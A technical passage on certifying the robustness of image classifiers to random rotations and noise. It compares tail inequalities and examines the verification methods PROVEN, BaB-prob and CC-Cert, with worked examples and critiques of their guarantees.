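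A single bad range of angles can prevent an otherwise very stable image from being certified. Suppose that $d$ is 0.25 and that $Z$ is 0.05 at nearly every angle, but 0.90 on a range of angles with total probability $10^{-6}$. The true failure probability is at most $10^{-6}$, well within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, but the Chernoff-Cramér bound is 0.067, which is far above it.

A network's probabilities usually vary continuously with the angle, so $Z$ usually doesn't jump. But a sharp softmax can move $Z$ from near 0 to near 1 within a tiny range of angles, which leaves almost no outcomes just above $d$. The bound is then as loose as it would be if $Z$ did jump.

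Capping $Z$ at $d$ makes the bound tight in the limit but doesn't help in practice. The capped variable $\min(Z, d)$ reaches $d$ exactly when $Z$ does and never exceeds it, so the bound approaches $\mathbb{P}(Z \ge d)$ as $t$ grows. But at large $t$, the moment generating function of the capped variable is essentially $e^{td}\,\mathbb{P}(Z \ge d)$, so computing it amounts to computing the probability that the user set out to bound.

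### Markov and Cantelli on the same cases

Markov's inequality can also be applied to $Z$ directly, without the exponential, which gives $\mathbb{E}[Z]/d$. Cantelli's inequality uses the variance as well. For a variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and any positive $u$,

$$\mathbb{P}(Z - \mu \ge u) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + u^2}.$$

Lugosi's lecture notes *Concentration-of-measure inequalities* (2004) give a three-line proof. Let $X = Z - \mu$. Since $X$ has mean zero, $u = \mathbb{E}[u - X]$. Dropping the outcomes with $X \ge u$, where $u - X$ is zero or negative, cannot lower the expectation, so $u \le \mathbb{E}[(u - X)\mathbf{1}\{X < u\}]$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $u^2 \le \mathbb{E}[(u-X)^2]\,\mathbb{P}(X < u) = (\sigma^2 + u^2)\,\mathbb{P}(X < u)$, and rearranging gives $\mathbb{P}(X \ge u) \le \sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + u^2)$.

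The table compares these bounds when the distribution is exactly known. The Gaussian rows have mean 0.10 and threshold 0.25, with the standard deviation chosen to give the stated tail probability. Negative values, which make up at most 2% of outcomes, count as zero. The last column gives the moment bound, discussed later, which is the smallest value of $\mathbb{E}[Z^k]/d^k$ over whole numbers $k$.

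| Distribution of $Z$ | True tail | Markov | Cantelli | Chernoff-Cramér | Best moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $10^{-3}$ | 0.40 | 0.095 | $8.4 \times 10^{-3}$ | $6.6 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Gaussian | $10^{-4}$ | 0.40 | 0.067 | $9.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | $7.8 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Gaussian | $10^{-6}$ | 0.40 | 0.042 | $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $9.8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Uniform | $10^{-4}$ | 0.50 | 0.25 | $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ |
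| 0 or 1, $d = 1/2$ | $10^{-4}$ | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.02 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |

For the Gaussian, Markov's and Cantelli's bounds are too loose to be useful as certificates. Cantelli's bound reaches $10^{-4}$ only when the threshold is 100 standard deviations above the mean. For the variable that is 0 or 1, both are tighter than the Chernoff-Cramér bound. Markov's bound is $2q$, and Cantelli's is $4q(1-q)$, which is the square of the Chernoff-Cramér bound.

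The reversal occurs because the two bounds weight outcomes differently. Markov's inequality counts an outcome $z$ as $z/d$, so a jump to twice the threshold $d$ counts as 2, compared with 100 under the exponential. But an ordinary outcome of 0.10 counts as 0.4, which is far too much when such outcomes make up almost the whole distribution. The exponential is steep enough to give these ordinary outcomes little weight, though it gives extreme ones a lot.

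For the image whose bad range has probability $10^{-6}$, Cantelli's bound is $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ and the Chernoff-Cramér bound is 0.067, so only Cantelli's bound would let it pass at $10^{-4}$. The simpler bound's advantage is fragile because it depends on $Z$ being exactly 0.05 at all other angles. If $Z$ varied there with a standard deviation of just 0.01, Cantelli's bound would rise to about 0.0025. When the distribution is known, a user can compute every bound and keep the smallest, since each is valid.

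### The moment bound is never worse

Markov's inequality can also be applied to powers of $Z$. If $Z$ is never negative, then $\mathbb{P}(Z \ge d) \le \mathbb{E}[Z^k]/d^k$ for every whole number $k$. The function $z^k$ is steep when $k$ is large, much like $e^{tz}$ when $t$ is large. Philips and Nelson proved in 1995 that the best of these moment bounds is never worse than Chernoff's.

Let $m$ be the smallest value of $\mathbb{E}[Z^k]/d^k$ over $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ Then $\mathbb{E}[Z^k] \ge m\,d^k$ for every $k$. Expand the exponential as a power series. All its terms are non-negative, so the expectation can be taken term by term:

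$$M(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{t^k\,\mathbb{E}[Z^k]}{k!} \ge m \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{(td)^k}{k!} = m\,e^{td}.$$

Multiplying by $e^{-td}$ gives $e^{-td}M(t) \ge m$. This holds for every positive $t$, including the one that minimizes the left side, so the Chernoff-Cramér bound is at least $m$.

Lugosi sets this result as an exercise, with the minimum over positive $k$ only. That version has a trivial exception when $Z$ always equals $2d$, because every moment bound with positive $k$ is then at least 2, while the Chernoff bound approaches 1 as $t$ shrinks. Including $k = 0$, whose bound is always 1, removes the exception.

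The gain is modest for the Gaussian, about 20% in the table, and a factor of 100 for the variable that is 0 or 1. Why, then, does anyone use Chernoff's bound? The answer lies in sums. If $S = X_1 + \dots + X_n$ and the terms are independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tS}] = \mathbb{E}[e^{tX_1}] \times \dots \times \mathbb{E}[e^{tX_n}],$$

so the user needs only the moment generating function of each term. The $k$-th moment of $S$ has no such formula. It expands into $n^k$ products, which the user has to sort and count. The factorisation also makes the bound shrink exponentially with $n$. In its obituary of Chernoff, who died in July 2026, the blog Computational Complexity (*Herman Chernoff (1923-2026)*, 2026) gives the example of 10,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. The probability of at most 2,500 heads is below $10^{-18}$. Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the variance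 of the sum, gives 0.8%.

The bound loses this advantage when applied to a classifier's $Z$, which is a single variable rather than a sum. With samples of $Z$, averaging $Z^k$ is no harder than averaging $e^{tZ}$. The proof above also applies to these averages, so the moment estimate would never exceed the exponential one. Whether the smaller estimate is also safe depends on sampling error.

### Cramér's theorem and the single network

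Chernoff's bound has a reputation for being sharp, and Cramér's theorem is the main reason. Let $\bar{Z}_n$ be the average of $n$ independent copies of $Z$. By the factorisation, $\mathbb{P}(\bar{Z}_n \ge d) \le e^{-nI(d)}$. In its modern form, Cramér's theorem adds that for any $d$ between the mean and the maximum of $Z$,

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n}\log \mathbb{P}(\bar{Z}_n \ge d) = -I(d).$$

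So the exponent is the best possible, and no bound that shrinks at a faster exponential rate can hold for all large $n$.

Cramér proved something more precise, under the extra condition that the distribution of $Z$ has a part with a density. For large $n$ the true probability is close to

$$\frac{e^{-nI(d)}}{t\,\sigma_t\sqrt{2\pi n}},$$

where $t$ is the best temperature and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the tilted distribution. The bound is therefore too large by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{n}$, while both quantities shrink exponentially. For a Gaussian with $n = 1$, the formula gives the factor $s\sqrt{2\pi}$ found above.

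The limit concerns logarithms divided by $n$, so the bound can still be far from the probability itself. Take 101 independent copies of the variable that is 1 with probability $10^{-4}$ and 0 otherwise. The probability that their average is at least 1/2 is $2.0 \times 10^{-175}$, and the bound is $2.5 \times 10^{-172}$. The logarithms differ by less than 2%, as the theorem would suggest, but the bound is too large by a factor of nearly 1,300, compared with 200 for a single copy.

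For a certificate, $n$ is 1, because the classifier receives one rotated photograph and either fails or doesn't. Sampling 10,000 angles doesn't change this, because the samples are used only to estimate $M(t)$, and the event still involves one $Z$. A system that averaged the network's outputs over many independently perturbed copies of the input could benefit from the theorem, but like a smoothed classifier, it would have its own failure probability.

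A single $Z$ can still behave like a sum if the perturbation has many independent parts. When noise affects each of 3,072 pixel values independently and the network responds almost linearly, the change in its scores is a sum of thousands of small terms, so it is close to Gaussian. A bound on the signed margin of the logits should then be too large by a factor of about ten at the tolerances discussed here. A rotation has only one random number, the angle, so there are no independent terms to average, and the bound may be anywhere from nearly exact to useless.

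## Bounds computed from the network's structure

For independent pixel noise, a user who knows the network's weights and the range of the noise can derive a bound on the moment generating function without sampling, so $\alpha = 0$. The derivation is simplest when the noise terms add up, as in a linear network. Real networks aren't linear, and the methods differ mainly in how they handle the nonlinearity.

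### Hoeffding's lemma and inequality

Let $W$ be a random variable with mean zero whose values lie in an interval of width $w$. Hoeffding's lemma limits its moment generating function for every $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tW}] \le e^{t^2w^2/8}.$$

The tilted distribution gives a short proof. The second derivative of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{tW}]$ is the variance of $W$ under the tilted distribution. Tilting changes the probabilities of the possible values but not the values themselves, so the tilted variable still lies in an interval of width $w$. Its variance is at most $w^2/4$, the variance of a variable that equals each endpoint with probability one half. The logarithm and its first derivative are zero at $t = 0$, so integrating the variance bound twice shows that the logarithm is at most $t^2w^2/8$.

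For a sum $S$ of independent terms with widths $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the moment generating functions multiply. Putting the product into the Chernoff bound and choosing the best temperature, $t = 4s/\sum_i w_i^2$, gives Hoeffding's inequality:

$$\mathbb{P}(S \ge s) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2s^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\right).$$

The bound uses only the terms' ranges, zero means and independence. With many terms, it is far stronger than when applied to the single variable $Z$, because the worst case grows with the sum of the ranges' widths, while the bound depends on the sum of the squared widths.

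### PROVEN: linear bounds first, then a tail inequality

Using the inequality on a network requires finding a sum within the network. The PROVEN method of Weng and colleagues takes that sum from existing worst-case analyses. The user first picks a box around the image, in which each pixel value may change by at most $r$. A published worst-case verification method (Fast-Lin, CROWN or CNN-Cert) then computes the range of values each neuron can take over the box.

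A ReLU neuron, the most common kind, forms a weighted sum $y$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, y)$. If $y$ keeps the same sign throughout the box, the neuron is already linear there. If $y$ can range from -1 to 1, the output has a kink, and the method encloses it between two lines. Fast-Lin uses the parallel lines $y/2$ and $(y+1)/2$, which are half a unit apart, while CROWN adapts the lower line to each neuron. CNN-Cert extends the approach to convolutional networks. Substituting the lines layer by layer leaves a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the noise $\delta$. For the correct class against one rival class $j$, whose margin is $m_j$,

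$$m_j(x + \delta) \ge b + a \cdot \delta \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ in the box}.$$

A worst-case analysis takes the most harmful $\delta$, which lowers the right-hand side to $b - r\|a\|_1$, where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. PROVEN asks instead how often $b + a \cdot \delta$ drops to zero or below. If the entries of $\delta$ are independent with mean zero, the term $a_i\delta_i$ has width $2r|a_i|$, and Hoeffding's inequality gives, for positive $b$,

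$$\mathbb{P}(m_j \le 0) \le \exp\left(-\frac{b^2}{2r^2\|a\|_2^2}\right),$$

where $\|a\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients.

For example, 400 coefficients of size 0.1 give $\|a\|_2 = 2$ and $\|a\|_1 = 40$. With $b = 0.5$ and $r = 0.05$, the worst-case loss is $0.05 \times 40 = 2.0$, four times the available 0.5, so the worst-case check fails. Hoeffding's bound on the failure probability is $e^{-12.5}$, or about $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$. The bound is so small because the worst case requires all 400 pixels to move to the harmful end of their range together, which almost never happens under independent noise.

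This bound covers one rival class. With ten classes, the user adds the bounds for all nine rivals. If all nine equaled this one, the total would be $3.4 \times 10^{-5}$, still below a tolerance of $10^{-4}$.

Hoeffding's inequality also loses some information because it uses only the range of the noise. For noise uniform on $[-r, r]$, the moment generating function of $a_i\delta_i$ is at most $\exp(t^2r^2a_i^2/6)$, whereas Hoeffding's lemma gives $\exp(t^2r^2a_i^2/2)$. The tighter estimate triples the exponent in the final bound, which falls to $e^{-37.5}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-17}$, in the example. Weng and colleagues also mention computing the exact distribution of the sum by convolution, but recommend it only for a small number of inputs.

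### Correlated noise and Gaussian noise

PROVEN has no sound tail inequality for correlated bounded noise. Weng and colleagues remark that their Hoeffding result extends to correlated variables if the sum is symmetric about zero, but symmetry is not sufficient. Suppose that all 400 pixels shift together, by +0.05 or -0.05 with equal probability, and that all the coefficients are positive. The sum is then +2.0 or -2.0, which is symmetric about zero, yet the linear bound turns negative half of the time rather than 3.7 times in a million. A change in brightness is noise of this kind. The paper's closing section lists tighter bounds for correlated bounded noise as future work, but a valid one is still missing.

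For Gaussian noise, PROVEN computes the probability that $b + a \cdot \delta$ is negative without using an inequality. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian, even if they are correlated, so the probability is $\Phi(-b/\sigma_a)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\sigma_a^2 = a\Sigma a^\top$ for noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

The linear bound holds only inside the box, but Gaussian noise has no fixed range. Weng and colleagues therefore limit the standard deviation of each pixel to a third of the box's half-width, so that 99.7% of the density falls inside. That figure is correct for one pixel, but for the 784 pixels of an image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the chance that all of them stay inside is $0.9973^{784}$, or about 12%. In the example above, independent noise with standard deviation $0.05/3$ gives $\Phi(-15)$,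 about $4 \times 10^{-51}$. But the linear bound does not apply to about 88% of the draws, so the guaranteed limit on the failure probability is about 88%.

To fix this, the user widens the box and adds to the bound the probability that the perturbation falls outside the box. If half of a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ is reserved for that probability, 784 pixels need a half-width of about 5.4 standard deviations instead of 3. But a wider box makes the linear bounds looser, and in the published results that looseness matters more than any other factor.

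### Certified radii

Weng and colleagues searched for the largest half-width $r$ at which the Hoeffding bound guarantees a positive margin with a given probability. They compared it with the largest $r$ that CROWN (for fully connected networks) or CNN-Cert (for convolutional networks, or CNNs) certifies against every perturbation. Pixel values run from -0.5 to 0.5. The figures are averages over 10 test images for the fully connected networks and 100 for the CNNs. "3×1024" means three layers of 1,024 neurons.

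| Data and network | Worst-case radius | Radius at 99.99% | Radius at 5% | 99.99% radius ÷ worst-case radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×1024, ReLU | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 0.05818 | 1.76 |
| MNIST 3×1024, ReLU | 0.02397 | 0.03524 | 0.03601 | 1.47 |
| MNIST 4×1024, ReLU | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10 5×2048, ReLU | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 0.00265 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-10 7×1024, ReLU | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 | 1.11 |
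| MNIST 2-layer CNN, ReLU | 0.04565 | 0.06367 | 0.07181 | 1.39 |
| MNIST 2-layer CNN, arctan | 0.03747 | 0.13114 | 0.23028 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-10 5-layer CNN, ReLU | 0.00402 | 0.00465 | 0.00473 | 1.16 |
| TinyImageNet 7-layer CNN, ReLU | 0.07245 | 0.07367 | 0.07370 | 1.02 |

These numbers are ambiguous because the theorem allows noise throughout the box of half-width $r$, but the description of the experiments limits each pixel's noise to the worst-case radius. The worst-case analysis already rules out failures from noise that small, so the larger radii are informative only if the noise fills the larger box.

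Even then, most of the gains are small. With $a$ and $b$ held fixed, the radius in the example above would grow from 0.0125 in the worst case to 0.058 at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, a ratio of 4.7. Only one network in the table comes near that ratio, and the 5% column shows why. With fixed $a$ and $b$, lowering the guarantee from 99.99% to 5%, which is close to no guarantee, would multiply the radius by 13. For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the radius grows only from 0.00209 to 0.00210, so $b$ must be falling sharply as the box widens. Slightly beyond that radius, the linear bound is negative even at $\delta = 0$, so it can no longer show that the network labels the untouched image correctly, and no tail inequality can help.

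Better linear bounds increase the radius at 99.99% more than they increase the worst-case radius. For the 2×1024 network on MNIST, going from Fast-Lin to CROWN raises the worst-case radius by 9% (from 0.02904 to 0.03158) and the radius at 99.99% by 56% (from 0.03572 to 0.05560), according to the preprint by Weng and colleagues.

Another of their experiments suggests how conservative the certified radius is. It tested 100 correctly labelled images with up to 300,000 random draws of noise each. On the 5×2048 CIFAR-10 network, uniform noise of up to ±0.02 caused a failure for 13% of the images. The other 87% had no failures, even though this radius is more than seven times the certified 0.00264. Having no failures in 300,000 draws suggests a failure probability of around $10^{-5}$ or less, so the true radius for a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ is probably several times larger than the certified one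 for most images.

### Variation estimated at the training points

When linear bounds are loose, an alternative is to estimate how strongly the network responds to noise instead of proving a limit on its response. In *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Feed-forward Neural Networks*, Couellan (2021) bounds the probability that random noise moves a network's output away from its nominal value by a given threshold. He derives this concentration inequality with the Cramér-Chernoff method, which is also used to derive Hoeffding's inequality, but his bound depends on the network's local variation, estimated at the training points. For a classifier, the threshold could be the half-margin computed on the logits.

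The same inequality gives a condition on the network, which Couellan turns into a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss. He found that the tail estimates matched the observed robustness very well on various public datasets. *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Deep Neural Networks*, the companion paper on dense networks, reports the same for three public regression datasets.

Measurements of the network's variation at the training points are good evidence for an estimate of the failure probability, but they are not enough for a certificate. A certificate must not fall below the true probability except with a known, small probability $\alpha$, whereas an accurate estimate may fall below it about half the time. The measurements give no such $\alpha$, because the network can be steeper between the training points than at any of them. For example, a ReLU neuron that is inactive at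 a training point contributes nothing to the variation measured there, but a little noise may activate it.

Because the estimated variation appears in the exponent, any error in it is magnified in the bound. In the earlier example, replacing $\|a\|_2$ with an estimated variation of 2 again gives a bound of $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$. If the true variation is 4, the exponent shrinks by a factor of four and the valid bound is $e^{-3.1}$, or 4.4%. Underestimating the variation by a factor of two therefore makes the bound about 12,000 times too small.

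The inequality doesn't have this problem when used as a training aid, since a network that responds less strongly tends to be more stable whether or not the number is exact. Using the same data for training and for the estimate carries some risk, though, because a penalty that lowers the variation at the training points may lower it less elsewhere. The estimate would then become more optimistic about the inputs the user relies on it for.

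### Gaussian noise and the Lipschitz constant

A proven limit on the variation turns the estimate back into a certificate. Suppose that the signed margin $m$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that a change of Euclidean length $\ell$ in the image never changes the margin by more than $L\ell$. If independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ falls on every pixel, then for any positive $s$,

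$$\mathbb{P}\big(m \le \mathbb{E}[m] - s\big) \le \exp\left(-\frac{s^2}{2L^2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This is also a Chernoff bound. The moment generating function of the shortfall $\mathbb{E}[m] - m$ is no larger than that of a Gaussian with standard deviation $L\sigma$, though this is harder to prove than Hoeffding's lemma. The number of pixels does not appear in the bound, which holds however nonlinear the network is, and the signed margin covers all rival classes at once. With a mean margin of 0.5, $L = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, setting $s = 0.5$ bounds the failure probability by $e^{-12.5}$, the same $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ as before.

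$\mathbb{E}[m]$ is the average margin under noise, which may be lower than the margin on the clean image. The Lipschitz constant alone limits the difference only to $L\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or 5.5 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image in this example, which is too loose to be useful. Sampling gives a tighter bound. By the same inequality, the average margin over 100 noisy copies exceeds the true mean by 0.05 or more with probability at most $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$. A measured average of 0.55 is therefore enough to certify a true mean above 0.5. The certificate now has a small nonzero $\alpha$ and requires 100 runs of the network.

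When this bound is too weak to be useful, the cause is usually a large $L$. A guaranteed constant is normally computed by multiplying the layers' largest stretching factors. Five layers with a factor of 3 each give $L = 243$, and at $\sigma = 0.05$ the mean margin would have to be about 52 for a bound of $10^{-4}$. The product is accurate only if every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can, which rarely happens in a trained network. A constant that holds only near the image can be much smaller, but the noise can leave that region, and the probability that it does must be added to the bound. The bound is therefore practical mainly for networks designed to have a small $L$.

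### Branch and bound

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) removes, one at a time, the kinks that loosen PROVEN's linear bounds. It takes a ReLU neuron whose input $y$ can have either sign and splits the problem into a branch with $y \ge 0$ and a branch with $y < 0$. The neuron is exactly linear in each branch, so new linear bounds are tighter. The algorithm uses them to compute lower and upper limits on the probability that the noise falls in the branch and the margin is positive. It adds the lower limits and the upper limits separately over all branches, and if the totals don't settle whether the classifier can be certified, it splits the branch with the widest gap between its limits. The procedure always ends because a network has finitely many neurons, and its answer is correct if the probabilities are computed exactly.

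BaB-prob settles many more cases than PROVEN. Wang and Tsiotras added Gaussian noise to 30 images per network and allowed 120 seconds per image to determine whether the correct class beats one randomly chosen rival with probability at least 95%. They counted a case as settled if the method proved either that the network meets this threshold or that it misses it. On an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, their version of PROVEN settled 23% of the cases, while BaB-prob settled all of them in about 6 seconds on average. With ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, PROVEN settled 7% and BaB-prob 57%. On a CIFAR-10 convolutional network with four hidden layers, PROVEN settled 3% and BaB-prob 33%, using the better of two rules for choosing which neuron to split. PROVEN takes only a few hundredths of a second per image, so trying it first adds little time.

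A threshold of 95% corresponds to a tolerance of 5%, which is 500 times looser than $10^{-4}$. The reported certificates also carry sampling error, because Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probability for each branch from 100,000 random draws. This probability involves several linear conditions at once, which makes it slow to compute exactly in high dimensions. Using a formula with estimated variances, they calculated a confidence above $1 - 10^{-4}$ in over 99.5% of the solved cases.

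This shortcut needs a very large number of samples when the tolerance is small. Suppose there are two branches, each with probability one half, and the estimated lower limits add up to exactly 1. For a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ and the same confidence, the shortcut's formula requires about 920 million draws per branch, because the errors in the two separate estimates don't cancel. Running the network itself on 92,000 noisy images without seeing a failure would give the same assurance. If a method samples the noise anyway, the linear bounds seem to add little to running the network directly, at least when certifying a small failure probability. The structural approach keeps its advantage only where the last step is exact, as it is for PROVEN's single linear condition.

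### Rotations and blurs

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't give a useful bound for a rotation, where the angle is the only random number. If $b + a\theta$ can reach zero for a centred angle $\theta$, the upper bound is at least 61%, as it was for $Z$. The same problem arises with a blur of random strength.

When there are only a few random numbers, however, the user can divide their range into smaller pieces. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute and refine lower and upper bounds on output probabilities. They prove that the algorithm is sound and, under mild conditions, complete. Wang and Tsiotras class it as a method that splits the input space, and compare it with BaB-prob. On ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, it settled 92% of the cases, while BaB-prob settled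 48%. On medium-sized networks for CIFAR-100, with 3,072 inputs, it settled 7%, while BaB-prob settled 57%. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, also divide the input space, using regression trees. They use random samples to help find the safety boundary, but the resulting range for the safe probability is guaranteed. Their benchmarks include ACAS Xu and a controller for a rocket lander.

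A rough calculation suggests that this could work for the rotated photograph. The geometry limits how much the pixels of a 32×32 image can change between neighbouring angles. If a worst-case analysis certifies a radius of 0.00228 at every angle, which was the average for unrotated images on the 5×2048 network, then each check covers about 0.0084°, and about 2,400 checks cover the range from -10° to 10°. At a few hundredths of a second each, the checks would take a minute or two in total. The result would hold for every angle in that range, including angles that an attacker chooses.

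The radius will be smaller at angles where the network's confidence is lower, so the number of checks would be higher. For deep networks, the linear bounds may certify almost nothing. Each additional parameter also multiplies the number of checks. A rotation combined with a brightness change would need millions of checks at the same resolution, and adding a random blur would raise this to more than ten billion.

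## Estimating the bound from samples: the CC-Cert procedure

Sampling avoids this growth in computation. A thousand random changes take a thousand runs of the network whether each change has one parameter or three, and the user needs only the network's outputs, not its weights. Pautov and colleagues released CC-Cert in September 2021 and published it in the AAAI conference proceedings the following June. It uses such a sample to estimate the moment generating function in the Chernoff-Cramér bound. An estimate that is too low can make the bound false, so CC-Cert repeats the estimate, keeps the largest result and enlarges it slightly.

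### The steps

For one image and its correct label, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original image, compute the half-margin $d$, and record whether the predicted label is correct.
2. Draw $n$ random perturbations, run the network on each perturbed image, and compute the output discrepancies $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$.
3. For each temperature $t$ on a fixed list, average $e^{tZ_i}$ over the draws and divide by $e^{td}$.
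4. Keep the smallest of these values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh draws until there are $k$ values, take the largest, and divide it by a safety factor $\delta$ just below 1.

In symbols, with $Z_{ij}$ for draw $i$ of repeat $j$, the result is

$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{\delta}\,\max_{j \le k}\,\min_t\, Y_j(t), \qquad Y_j(t) = e^{-td}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{tZ_{ij}}.$$

If $\hat{b}$ exceeds 1, the algorithm returns 1. The image counts as certified at tolerance $\varepsilon$ if the network labels the original correctly and $\hat{b} < \varepsilon$. Pautov and colleagues use $n = 200$, $k = 30$ and $\delta = 0.9$, so each image takes 6,000 runs of the network plus one for the original.

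A small example illustrates steps 2 and 3. Suppose four random rotations of the photograph, which has $d = 0.25$, give $Z$ values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20. At $t = 40$, the terms $e^{t(Z_i - d)}$ are 0.0003, 0.0025, 0.0055 and 0.1353, and their average is 0.036. The largest $Z$ accounts for 94% of the average.

### Why it keeps the largest of several averages

At a useful temperature, most values of $e^{tZ}$ are moderate and a few are very large. A small sample often misses the large ones, so its average is more likely to be too low than too high. Taking the largest of $k$ independent averages makes an underestimate much less likely, since the result is too low only if all $k$ averages are too low.

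Theorem 1 of Pautov and colleagues puts a number on this. It concerns a variable in $[0,1]$, here $Z$, and assumes that $\xi = e^{tZ}$ is positively skewed and that its coefficient of variation $C_v$, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 1. The chance that $\hat{b}$ falls below the exact bound $e^{-td}\,\mathbb{E}[\xi]$ is then less than

$$\left(1 + \frac{n(1-\delta)^2}{C_v^2}\right)^{-k}.$$

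The derivation takes two steps. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of $\xi$, and let $\bar{\xi}$ be its average over $n$ draws, which has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/n$. Cantelli's inequality also holds for the lower tail. Applying it to a shortfall of $(1-\delta)\mu$ gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\bar{\xi} < \delta\mu) \le \frac{\sigma^2/n}{\sigma^2/n + (1-\delta)^2\mu^2} = \frac{1}{1 + n(1-\delta)^2/C_v^2}.$$

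The largest of the $k$ averages is below $\delta\mu$ only if all of them are. The averages are independent, so the probabilities multiply, which gives the power $k$. If the largest average is at least $\delta\mu$, dividing it by $\delta$ gives a value of at least $\mu$.

With $n = 200$, $\delta = 0.9$ and $C_v = 1$, each average falls short with probability at most $1/(1+2) = 1/3$, and all 30 fall short with probability at most $(1/3)^{30}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-15}$. The paper gives a looser bound, $2^{-30}$ or about $9 \times 10^{-10}$, because it states only that each probability is below one half once $n$ exceeds $C_v^2/(1-\delta)^2$, which is 100 here.

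If the theorem applies, this figure is also an upper limit on $\alpha$, the certificate's error rate. When the original label is correct, the exact bound is at least the failure probability $p$, so an estimate slightly below the exact bound can still be above $p$.

The proof doesn't use the skewness, and it uses the range of $Z$ only to ensure that the variance is finite. The guarantee does depend on $C_v$ being about 1, because at $C_v = 10$ the same formula gives 55% instead of $5 \times 10^{-15}$.

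Grouping the draws makes the limit on the chance of a shortfall much smaller. If the user averaged all 6,000 draws together, Cantelli's inequality would limit that chance to 1/61, or 1.6%. Using 30 groups makes the bound somewhat larger, however. At $C_v = 1$, the largest of 30 averages is typically about 14% above the mean, and dividing by 0.9 raises the excess to about 27%. This increase is negligible next to a tolerance that ranges over powers of ten.

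The paper attributes the inequality in the proof to Paley and Zygmund, but its form is Cantelli's. The label is defensible because a sharper version of the Paley-Zygmund inequality coincides with Cantelli's. The usual version states that a non-negative variable $X$ exceeds $\delta\,\mathbb{E}[X]$ with probability at least $(1-\delta)^2\,\mathbb{E}[X]^2/\mathbb{E}[X^2]$. With the settings above, this is too weak to be useful, since it only limits the chance of a shortfall to 99% for one average and 74% for all 30 together.

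### Choosing the temperature from the same sample

The theorem holds for one temperature fixed before sampling. But the algorithm picks the temperature with the smallest estimate in every repeat, which favours temperatures at which the average happens to be too low.

For the four rotations above, raising $t$ from 40 to 100 lowers the estimate from 0.036 to 0.0017. At $t = 1{,}000$ the estimate is $5 \times 10^{-23}$, which no sample of four rotations can justify. When every sampled $Z$ is below $d$, every term $e^{t(Z_i - d)}$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so the minimum is always at the highest temperature on the list.

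A single draw with $Z \ge d$, however, contributes a term of at least 1 at every temperature, so the average over 200 draws is at least 0.005 and $\hat{b}$ is at least 0.0056. That exceeds every tolerance in the paper's experiments, the loosest of which is $10^{-4}$. With the published settings and exact arithmetic, an image therefore gets its certificate if it is correctly labelled and all 6,000 values of $Z$ stay below $d$ by a small margin. A margin of 0.001 is always enough for a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, and a margin of 0.0024 is always enough for $10^{-10}$. The rest of the distribution of $Z$ hardly matters, although using it is supposed to be the method's advantage over counting failures.

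For the earlier photograph with a roughly Gaussian $Z$, the true probability of $Z \ge d$ is $8.8 \times 10^{-5}$. In about 55% of runs, all 6,000 draws would stay far enough below $d$ for the algorithm to report a bound under $10^{-7}$, nearly 900 times smaller than the true probability. If the user fixed $t$ at 93.75, the best temperature for this distribution, the reported bound would fall below the true probability in fewer than one run in ten billion. The algorithm's choice of temperature therefore causes the false bounds in this example.

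The algorithm matches the theorem again if the user chooses one temperature from a pilot sample, a separate set of perturbations, then discards that sample and runs the remaining steps with fresh draws at that temperature. The user also needs a cap on the temperature, which could be around 100 for this photograph. Without a cap, minimising the pilot's estimate would nearly always select the highest temperature on the list again, because a pilot of 200 draws from this photograph would nearly always have every $Z$ below $d$. At that temperature, $C_v$ is enormous and the theorem gives no protection.

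Alternatively, the user can keep the selection and enlarge the sample until the guarantee covers every temperature at once. With 500 temperatures, if the probability of a shortfall is at most 1/1,000 at each one, the probability of a shortfall at any of them is at most one half per repeat. At $C_v = 1$, this takes about 100,000 draws per repeat instead of 200, and $C_v$ must not exceed 1 at any temperature.

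### Spacing and overflow

Pautov and colleagues use 500 evenly spaced temperatures between $10^{-4}$ and $10^4$, so the first three are 0.0001, about 20 and about 40. About 450 of the 500 lie above 1,000, where the estimate depends almost entirely on the largest $Z$.

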